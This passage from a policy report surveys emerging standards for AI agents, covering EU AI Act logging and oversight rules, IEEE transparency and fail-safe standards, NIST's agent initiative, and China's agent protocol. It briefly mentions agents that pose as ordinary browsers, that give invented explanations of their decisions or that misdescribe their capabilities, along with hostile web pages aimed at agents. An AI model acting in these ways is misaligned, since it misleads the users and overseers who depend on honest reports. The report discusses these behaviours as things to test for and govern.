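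An agent that screens job applicants would be covered. But many agents are general-purpose, and an employer could tell one to sort CVs. Under the Act, someone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the legal duties of its provider. The original maker must normally supply them with documentation and technical access. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, exempts the maker from this if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An agent maker could therefore write "not for recruitment" into its terms, and an employer that ignored them would have to prove compliance without the maker's documents.

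The table compares the six safety properties with the projects on Portail Qualité's list. "EN" marks a European standard and "prEN" a draft of one.

| Property | SC 42 project | JTC 21 project |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | None by title | None by title |
| Limited and revocable authority | None by title | None by title |
| Human confirmation | Guidance on human oversight | Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) |
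| Auditable records | AI system logging | Logging (prEN 18229-1) |
| Ability to stop | None by title; related to human oversight | Part of the oversight that Article 14 requires |
| Tested limits on behaviour | Testing of AI | Cybersecurity (prEN 18282); accuracy of computer vision (prEN 18281) |

OAuth, WIMSE and the ITU have concentrated on the topics in the two empty rows. None of JTC 21's listed projects mentions agents in its title. This may not be a gap, since the Act applies to agents in the same way as to any other AI system, but a company would have to work out for itself how a general rule applies to an agent.

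### Logging and oversight for a hiring agent

CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, so most outsiders first see a draft at the public enquiry. But the Act sets the minimum that the two standards must achieve, and applying that minimum to an agent shows where a general standard could fall short.

Suppose an employer's agent receives 400 job applications. It reads the CVs, looks up the candidates online, asks another company's agent to verify their diplomas, ranks them and sends 380 rejections. Article 12 of the Act requires logs that help to identify risks, and that let the maker monitor the system after sale and the employer monitor it in use. For a simple scoring program, recording each CV and its score might be enough. Here, that log would omit the online searches and the other agent's reply, either of which could explain why a qualified candidate came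 last. A useful standard would require an entry for each tool call and each delegation, much as the AUDIT proposal at the IETF does. The Act also requires makers and employers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a subject that AUDIT's draft charter leaves to others.

Article 14's stop button is harder to apply. If a supervisor presses it after 150 rejections, the agent can stop sending messages, but it can't recall the ones it has sent. The other company's agent may also continue checking diplomas. A standard written for agents would have to define a "safe state" for a half-finished job and specify whether the stop command must reach other agents the first one has engaged. Otherwise, a maker could pass the test by showing only that its own program stops.

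Article 14 also requires less human confirmation than the payment rule. A person must be able to override the system, but for most high-risk uses no one has to approve each action beforehand. The ability to reverse a decision is of little use after an irreversible action. The person in charge also works for the employer, and the applicant has no say in whether the agent goes ahead. AP2's confirmation screen, by contrast, is for the person whose money is at stake.

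### Delays and new deadlines

High-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026, but the standards were not ready. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their structure and scope, how detailed the requirements were, and how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures they called exceptional to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The package also removed stages before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS.

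Legislators then postponed the rules themselves, partly because a private committee was slow to write the standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

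The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Agents change often, so many may soon lose the exemption, but their makers will have a reason to describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

CEN-CENELEC adopted the first of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives both dates). Companies have more than 13 months to adopt it before the rules for listed uses apply.

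EN 18286 serves the purpose that ISO/IEC 42001 could not. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that sell high-risk systems or put them into service. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how an organisation works, so a company could follow it completely and still have to show by other means that its hiring agent keeps adequate logs and can be stopped. The standards on those two points were still drafts in July, as were those on risk management, cybersecurity and bias, and neither of the two appears to have been cited since.

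The Digital Omnibus may also move some of this work to other venues. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements now counts, under certain conditions, as meeting those of the AI Act. ETSI is preparing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, so it could influence how well a high-risk agent has to resist attack. The Commission must request new standards that would let makers of regulated products show compliance with the AI Act and their product law together.

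### Common specifications

If suitable standards do not arrive, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself and adopt them with the approval of a committee of member states. Following them gives the same presumption of compliance as following a cited standard. The Commission may use this power only if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time and CEN and CENELEC have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that does not meet the request or does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A company may depart from common specifications, but it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

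In February 2026, the European Commission had no plans to use this power, although it was concerned about the delays. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which gives no presumption of compliance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was reluctant partly because the standards process draws on expertise from industry and other groups, which officials would have to replace. The option of writing common specifications is useful to the Commission even if it never does so, because JTC 21's members know they could lose control of the text. But this threat was probably weaker after the Digital Omnibus gave everyone more time.

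### Who writes the drafts

In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act. They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, with particular attention to start-ups and smaller companies. A cited standard is especially valuable to these companies, which can least afford lawyers to work out what "effectively overseen" means. Companies therefore have good reason to want a place on the committee that writes the standard.

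In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, classified 143 members of JTC 21 by affiliation and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, according to the article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Another 23 members (16 per cent) came from universities and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society.

According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. A March 2025 questionnaire from JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness appears to contradict this.

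The definitions could explain the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as corporate, and some of them may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. By its count, about 79 members were corporate and 64 were not. If eight consultants were reclassified as independent, corporate members would no longer be the majority. Some consultants do work for AI companies, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants them to disclose their clients, which would settle how to count them.

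Both counts have other weaknesses. JTC 21's official list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so an outsider has to find affiliations elsewhere and may miss some or get them wrong. The questionnaire relied on experts' self-reports, and its results are behind a login. Neither count shows who attends, who writes the text or whose comments the editors accept. Both counts also predate the small group that took over the six delayed drafts and may have influenced them more than most of the 143 members did.

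Consumer and worker groups have a better position here than in most other venues. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions in standards work, and the EU helps fund them. ANEC, the consumer organisation, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. The trade unions' confederation gets €366,000 and leads the task group on inclusiveness. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

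These groups still struggle with the long procedures and the cost of taking part, and only national bodies can vote. But a consumer group that could afford to send one person to the IETF would find colleagues already working in JTC 21.

### The argument about delegated decisions

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this system in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that standards bodies would do much of the Act's real rule-making. The Act's requirements are broad, and a company that follows a harmonised standard does not have to interpret them itself. Most companies will therefore follow the standard, and the people who write it will decide what the law means in practice. They work in private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, and the European Parliament has no binding say over the standards.

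If one employee supervises 400 of the hiring agent's decisions in an hour, she has nine seconds for each. A limit on that rate would appear in a standard as an engineering figure, but deciding whether nine seconds allows effective oversight means deciding how much protection an applicant deserves from a machine's mistake. If the standard allowed that rate, the employer's supplier would benefit from the legal presumption, and a rejected applicant who thought the oversight inadequate would have to overcome it.

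The Commission's main answer is that it keeps control because it writes the request and decides whether to cite the result. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and point out problems early but do not vote or draft. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a widely recognised standard, because it treated risk differently from the Act, which is good evidence that the Commission's control is real. Parliament can also object to a citation, although by then the standard is already in use.

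But the Commission describes standardisation as a private activity and believes it cannot interfere in technical content as long as the text fits the law. Under its checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting the legal requirements and also leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is hard to reconcile. For example, a drafter who writes "at least 30 seconds per decision" has interpreted "effectively overseen", while one who writes "sufficient time" has left each company, rather than Parliament, to pick the number.

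Supporters of the system also point out that standards need people who know how the products work. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it is weaker against disclosure, because a public list of experts and their employers would exclude nobody. The Commission's only stated concern about publishing such a list was the possible effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

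Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius seem right about where many of these choices are made. Their concern about a lack of control is somewhat less warranted than it was in 2021, because the Commission now takes part in the work and has shown that it will refuse a text. But this control works best against a standard that openly conflicts with the Act, and less well for a choice such as nine seconds or 30, where either number could be consistent with the law.

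### Free access to the standards

CEN and CENELEC's members sell the standards, so people affected by a standard could not always read it without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, and the Commission refused to protect the copyright. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal and an earlier judgment that had upheld it. The court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported, because harmonised standards have legal effects and form part of EU law.

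The ruling gives people a right to ask the Commission for a cited standard. It does not abolish copyright in standards or require CEN and CENELEC to stop selling them. In the Commission's view, it does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, which have no legal effect. An applicants' group can therefore ask for EN 18286, which the Commission has cited, but not for the working draft on human oversight.

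Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The Commission had told the group in January that transparency was already a key principle for standards bodies and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct (European Commission, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). But the code also restricts what participants may reveal about who else took part. During the inquiry, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting stage (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

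In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews their texts properly before approving them. She still asked the Commission to improve transparency, as announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Until transparency improves, a group that wants to change how much time a supervisor gets for each decision has to comment during the public enquiry or find a place in a national body's delegation.

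## Ethical requirements in IEEE engineering standards

JTC 21 writes requirements for logging and oversight because a law asks for them. The IEEE started similar work in 2016 without one, when it launched a Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. This led to the 7000 series, a set of standards projects that *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* calls a cornerstone of the initiative. (A "P" before a number marks a project that is not yet a standard.)

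*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists several of the early projects. Those on transparency and data privacy began in 2016, and those on fail-safe design and "nudging" (a machine's attempts to influence its user's behaviour or emotions) began in 2017. StandICT.eu's *Personal Data AI Agent Working Group* describes another early project, on a personal AI agent, whose scope included a warning about "black-box" decisions between machines. That project does not appear to have produced a standard.

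The IEEE treated these ethical questions as engineering work, so its experience helps to show whether a willing forum is enough.

### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, came out on 4 March 2022 (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, 2022). It covers software as well as robots and vehicles, so it could apply to a shopping agent. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft as it stood in July 2021. The draft defines transparency as giving someone honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that person can understand.

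Different people need different information, so the draft has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether the feature that a level requires is demonstrably present. Level 1 requires what a well-designed system would already have had in 2021, and some higher levels depended on unfinished research. The table shows two of the scales, in the shortened version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published.

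| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the situation before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records inputs, user commands and the robot's actions, with dates and times |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
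| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators get tools that help them visualise the log |

Suppose the shopping agent buys two pairs of gold sneakers instead of one, and its maker claims level 3 for accident investigators. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so an assessor could place a test order and check three things:

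1. The assessor can replay what the agent saw, such as the shop's pages (level 1).
2. The log shows the user's instruction, the shop's replies and each call to the basket and payment tools, all with times (level 2).
3. The log records decisions such as "payment timed out, trying another shop", in a format that follows an existing standard (level 3).

The log format is the difficult part. Winfield and colleagues noted that no standard log format existed for robots in general. For agents, AUDIT's formats and OpenTelemetry's conventions are both unfinished. An assessor would have to decide whether an unfinished format meets the requirement, so a requirement in an IEEE standard partly depends on work in other venues.

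Level 4 raises a different problem. In 2021, a robot that could explain its last action was beyond the state of the art. Any chatbot can now offer a plausible explanation, but it may have nothing to do with how the decision was made. An invented reason would not meet the draft's definition of transparency, which requires honesty, yet an assessor who only checked that the log had a "reason" field would pass the agent. A better test would change the circumstance the agent gives as its reason. If the agent says it chose a shop for its low price, the assessor could raise that price and see whether the agent goes elsewhere.

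Level 1 of the scale for the general public includes a simpler test: a system should identify itself as an autonomous system at the start of any interaction. The agents in the AI Agent Index that posed as ordinary browsers would probably fail. A website's operator could check whether an agent identifies itself from its first request.

However, a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A shopping agent with a good user manual could therefore comply even if it kept no log. Winfield and colleagues say a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and they want makers to state the level for each group. They recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a product needs. In one of their examples, the maker of a hospital cleaning robot chooses level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning,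 an agent that spends money and improvises should probably reach level 4, but its maker would decide.

### Fail-safe design in IEEE 7009

A fail-safe system moves to a safe condition when something breaks, as a lift's brakes grip when its cable snaps. IEEE 7009 applies this idea to autonomous systems. IEEE published the standard on 5 July 2024, seven years after the project began, and it is still active (IEEE, 2024). It mainly requires developers to build effective fail-safe mechanisms into their systems, using robust, transparent and accountable methods.

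In Wallace, *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to a list of 505 sources the working group compiled, the group's chair describes the standard as a framework of requirements. The project's original aim was more specific. According to StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the standard would include procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. A buyer could have used such a scale to compare two agents, but the IEEE's summary of the finished standard does not mention it.

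A typical failure for the shopping agent would be losing its connection after sending a payment but before receiving the receipt. A fail-safe agent would check whether the order had gone through before trying to pay again. A stop button serves a different purpose, because the user may want to stop an agent that is working as designed.

A follow-up project, P7009.1, comes closer to that. The proposed *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* would define capabilities that support intervention when a system behaves abnormally. These could include a stop command, though the published scope does not name one or set a time limit. IEEE approved the project in November 2024 and describes it as active, but its page for IEEE 7009 lists no current projects by the same working group.

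### Evidence of use

Researchers have taken up parts of IEEE 7001. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes it among the standards that bear on trustworthiness, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses "transparency" in line with the standard's definition. But the two worked examples in Winfield and colleagues' paper, the cleaning robot and a talking teddy bear called RoboTED, are fictional, and there appears to be no published assessment of a commercial AI agent against IEEE 7001 or 7009. No law or public tender appears to require either standard.

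The IEEE also runs a certification scheme, CertifAIEd, with its own criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessment can use all four sets of criteria or only some, so two products with the same mark may have met different criteria. The process has four phases: agreeing on the scope, identifying the ethical risks, assessing the product against the relevant criteria, and issuing the mark. The first trial was with Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's municipal utility company, and the City of Vienna later earned the mark.

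In 2026 the IEEE added a lighter option, in which a licensed assessor carries out a basic review. The assessor pays $999 a year for the licence, and the company pays $499 a year to list its product and $2,999 to upgrade to full certification. The IEEE acknowledges that these reviews do not meet the certification requirements, but the product may still carry a logo reading "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd", which a buyer could easily mistake for the full certification mark.

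A company can use IEEE 7001 internally without telling anyone, so the standard may be more widely used than it seems. Laws and public tenders are mostly open to inspection, so the absence of citations there is better evidence of low uptake. For CertifAIEd, the strength of the missing evidence falls between these two cases. Its page links to a public register of products but gives no total. But companies that pay for a mark usually advertise it, and the material that the IEEE offers with its 2026 option still features the Vienna project. This suggests that the scheme has few well-known customers.

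### Current projects on AI agents

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the IEEE approved at least 15 projects with "agent" or "agentic" in their titles. Some are very narrow, such as two approved in February 2026, one on agents for materials research and another on managing food waste in schools. The table shows the projects that apply most broadly to agents. It also includes an older project on interfaces, as well as P8000.1, which covers all kinds of AI systems.

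| Project | Subject | Sponsoring committee | Ballot | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3394 | Interfaces between language models, agents and users | Artificial Intelligence | Not stated | Interoperability |
| P3709 | Framework and requirements for agentic AI | Artificial Intelligence | Not stated | Unclear |
| P3763 | Identity and credentials in networks of agents | Computer Society's Standards Activities Board | Not stated | Both |
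| P3777 | Benchmarks for agents | Artificial Intelligence | Not stated | Performance |
| P3931 | Describing, registering and finding agents | Artificial Intelligence | Probably individual | Interoperability |
| P3945 series | Industrial agents and their links to tools and each other | Smart Manufacturing | Not stated | Interoperability |
| P7022 | Trustworthy agents in business software | Social Implications of Technology, with Artificial Intelligence | Not stated | Safety |
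| P8000.1 | Scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems | Entity Collaborative Activities Governance Board | Entity | Safety |

Most of the project pages do not give the ballot type. The entry for P3931 is inferred from *IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter, issue #2* (Galpin, 2026), which lists the project without marking it as entity-based. Galpin explains in another issue that entity-based projects are marked.

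IEEE P3931, the *Standard for Agent Description, Discovery, and Registry (ADDR) Interoperability*, would cover much of the same ground as the IETF's DAWN group. Developers would register what an agent can do, and other agents would search the register. According to Galpin's newsletter, the work matters for safety because an agent may misdescribe itself, and software is worse than people at noticing. The project therefore includes signatures, checks for misleading descriptions and a way to revoke an entry. Like DAWN, it excludes identity frameworks and trust scores. Revoking an entry would make an agent harder to find but would not stop it.

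P7022, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, deals with safety more directly. It would require businesses to trace an agent's actions back to the prompt, have people verify its work, and escalate cases in which it has low confidence. It would also include measures of how often an agent fails, for example by using the wrong tool. The standard would cover a retailer whose agent orders stock, but not a shopper whose agent buys sneakers for her own use.

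If that retailer's agent ordered 400 pairs instead of 40, the standard could require a record of the error and an alert to a human. It could not specify how the agent should have limited its plan or corrected itself, because the scope excludes "multi-step autonomous planning controls" and "corrective agent behavior mechanisms". MCP's Agents group similarly excluded an agent's internal workings from its scope.

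The remaining IEEE projects are harder to classify. The *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents* favours pass-or-fail measures, which would suit a test of whether an agent makes unauthorised purchases, but it lists "ethical compliance" only as something the benchmarks may include. The *Standard for a Framework for Trusted Digital Identity-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks* covers identity and authorised actions, which matter for both safety and interoperability. The *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* has a two-sentence scope that does not specify what the requirements cover.

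Most of the IEEE's agent projects concern interoperability, although the organisation also takes up ethical questions. The committee on social implications leads P7022, while the committees on AI and manufacturing do most of the interface work. An engineer who follows only the interface projects could miss the safety requirements, though joint sponsorship of P7022 should reduce that risk.

### Possible reasons for low uptake

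Price does little to explain why IEEE 7001 and 7009 are less well known than ISO/IEC 42001. The IEEE gives both standards away through a free-access programme, whereas ISO usually charges for 42001. CertifAIEd assessment costs money, but the listed fees for its lighter option are small for a company that sells AI agents.

The breadth of IEEE 7001 is a more convincing explanation. The same text has to work for toys, cars, medical software and chatbots, and Winfield and colleagues admit that the drafters sometimes struggled to foresee what people would want transparency for. A buyer who asks only for "IEEE 7001 compliance" is asking for very little, because a product can comply by meeting one level for one group. To get something useful, the buyer has to choose a level for each of up to five groups and justify each choice. An industry could do this once for all shopping agents, but none appears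 to have done so.

IEEE standards also lack the legal effect of harmonised standards, which only a European standards body can adopt. JRC (2023), a report from the European Commission's research service, compared IEEE standards with the draft AI Act, but the maker of a hiring agent that reached level 3 for investigators would still get no presumption that its logs satisfied the Act. Global Privacy Control showed how much a legal duty can change companies' behaviour. Still, a standard can spread without legal backing if buyers demand it. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption either, yet companies seek certificates for it because their customers ask for them.

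The leading AI companies also seem to have been largely absent. Of the 13 people who wrote the paper on IEEE 7001, nine worked at universities or university laboratories and four at companies, including NEC and Synchrony Financial. None worked for a leading AI developer. The working group had other members, so this is only suggestive. The choice of sponsors is further evidence, since IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* names its societies for vehicles, intelligent transport and robotics. The drafters were writing mainly for machines that move, several years before companies sold shopping agents.

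By contrast, the companies that wrote MCP also built the products that use it. But the developers' absence from the IEEE may be a result of weak demand for its standards as well as a cause. A company has little reason to send engineers to a working group if no customer or regulator will ask about the standard it writes.

The main obstacle is probably that no one has a reason to insist on the standard, and its broad wording makes this worse. The IEEE's willingness to write the standard was enough to produce a text with levels that an assessor can check. A large online marketplace could make one of those levels binding through its contracts, for example by admitting only agents that reach level 3 for accident investigators. It would also have to specify the log format, because the standard leaves that open.

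## How the United States and China influence agent standards

Governments can give companies a reason to follow a standard, something the IEEE's work on autonomous systems lacked. The United States and China both want to shape the rules for AI agents, but neither can dictate the text of an international standard. The American government asks questions, pays for research, publishes guidance and leaves most of the drafting to companies. In China, government departments choose the projects, oversee the committees and can make the finished standard compulsory.

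### NIST's agent initiative

On 17 February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that assesses advanced AI models, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars:

- industry-led standards for agents, and American leadership in international standards bodies;
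- open-source protocols that their own communities develop and maintain;
- research on agents' security and identity.

Under the first pillar, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and publishes voluntary guidelines. Under the second, according to NIST, the National Science Foundation funds security work on open-source projects, including agent protocols.

If NIST found that no standard lets a user stop an agent and every agent it has started, it could publish a guideline that describes a stop message and a way to test it. Engineers could take that text to the IETF or to MCP's maintainers, who could adopt it, weaken it or ignore it. NIST could influence the resulting standard by writing the first draft, although it would not control the decision.

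NIST has had this kind of influence before. In 2001, after an open international competition, it chose a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers as the Advanced Encryption Standard for US government use, and the IETF and other bodies built the cipher into their protocols. In 2006, NIST recommended a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. Researchers soon showed that whoever picked the generator's constants might be able to predict its output. NIST advised against using it in 2013, after press reports that the NSA had planted the weakness. Foreign engineers therefore have some reason to read NIST's work on agent identity closely.

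The initiative's stated aims may also make them cautious. NIST wants people around the world to benefit from agents, but it also wants to support industry's standards while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". A delegation from another country could fairly ask which of these aims an American proposal serves.

NIST began with two consultations. Its request for information on agent security closed on 9 March, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. It covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter their systems and act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Booth and colleagues propose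 a demonstration in NIST's cybersecurity laboratories using products already on sale. The result would be a practical guide, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Shaping the future of AI security*. A retailer could then copy a working set-up to give its purchasing agent a limited credential. The guide would probably favour identity standards that existing products support.

NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what holds back the adoption of agents in particular industries, including finance. It has since published its summary of the responses on security, but neither the practical guide nor a NIST guideline for agents appears to be out. Other agencies have moved faster, and on 30 April the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber security centre and others in publishing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a guide to the risks of agents and ways to reduce them.

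One part of the initiative could help with tested limits on behaviour, which MCP and A2A leave out. NIST says its security evaluations should inform "consumer comparison", so shoppers might one day be able to see which agents resist hostile web pages. However, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. If that instruction extends to agents, consumers won't have the results they need to compare them.

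### Circular A-119 and government purchasing

NIST's reliance on industry follows a long-standing federal policy. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless the consensus standards would be unlawful or impractical to use. It encourages officials to take part in standards bodies but forbids them to dominate those bodies.

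The circular is also relevant to the choice of venue, because it defines a consensus body by its openness, balance of interests, due process and appeals. The IETF and IEEE fit that definition fairly easily, but MCP fits less well because its Lead Maintainers can veto decisions. However, the 2016 revision states that agencies may also need standards from outside such bodies, particularly in information technology. A federal department could therefore still require the agents it buys to support MCP.

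Purchasing probably gives the government its strongest influence under this policy. A department could require that any agent it buys be able to stop within five seconds, and companies that wanted the contract would have to comply regardless of what a standards committee had decided. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects standards from NIST's initiative to reach procurement rules and the supervision of financial institutions, and advises those institutions to take part early. So far, none of NIST's work on agents appears to have become a procurement or supervisory requirement.

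### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
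|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | A published plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim) |

Each company made its own commitment to the January standards, so the six will apparently write six separate texts without a standards body. One company could require a stop command to halt its agent within five seconds while another allows five minutes, and both could pass an audit against their own standards. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Microsoft and Amazon, whose employees led the MCP group on agents, are not among the six.

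Companies' public promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to leave their internal standards vague or unpublished.

The government is still working out what it wants from these companies. Its task force adopted a charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due. The companies will therefore set their own minimums first, and the government may well start from what they have written. The government is unlikely to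 be much stricter, since one of the task force's aims is to prevent excessive regulation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

Secrecy also limits the US government's influence on standards bodies, because an engineer at the IETF can't build on a test that only the government and a few companies have read. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it.

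### The committees that write China's standards

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows how binding it is. GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z a non-binding guidance document. The Standardization Administration of China approves all three.

Two Chinese committees do most of the work on agents. TC28 covers information technology and is China's counterpart to JTC 1. The industry ministry administers it. Over 2,000 experts came to its annual meetings in May and June 2026, according to the *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies. TC260 covers cybersecurity. An agenda published by SESEC (2026) lists the committee's chairman as Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. A senior official of the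 regulator therefore leads a committee whose rules the regulator may later enforce. Circular A-119 would not allow an American agency to use such an arrangement to dominate a standards body.

Companies still do some of the drafting. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI, lists 22 organisations as drafters. Six are technology companies, including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi, and most of the others are state institutes, ministry data centres or state-owned banks.

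### China's protocol for agents

Industry bodies in China were writing rules for agents by 2025. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect that October as an association standard. The government's main technical text, GB/Z 185, followed in 2026. This seven-part guidance series introduces the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP) and covers identity, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, communication between agents, and tool use, topics that other venues have divided among themselves.

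The industry ministry says that MCP and A2A have not produced an international consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. It had the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) organise more than 70 companies to write the series. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how it works. If the maker of the sneaker-buying agent followed it, the steps would be roughly these:

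1. A registration service checks the agent, opens an account for it, gives it a unique identity code and issues its credentials.
2. The agent's maker registers a description of what the agent can do.
3. The agent finds the shop's agent through a discovery service.
4. Each agent verifies the other's identity before they exchange anything else.
5. The shop's system uses the verified identity to decide what the buyer's agent may do.

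If the agent then ordered 400 pairs, the registration service could suspend or revoke its identity. Other agents that followed the series would then refuse to deal with it, so suspension would do more than a single shop's block. But suspension would not stop the software from running, and the service would control it, not the shopper. The authorities could also misuse suspension against critics, a worry that New IP's reported "shut up command" also raised.

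On 8 May 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry and National Development and Reform Commission issued separate policy opinions on how agents should develop. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users should keep the final say over what an agent does on its own.

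| Property | GB/Z 185 (guidance) | Opinions of May 2026 (policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique code for each agent; mutual authentication | Registration platforms and digital identities |
| Limited and revocable authority | Access control; credentials that the service can revoke | Agents must not exceed the user's authorisation |
| Human confirmation | No part devoted to it | Some decisions reserved for users, who keep the final say |
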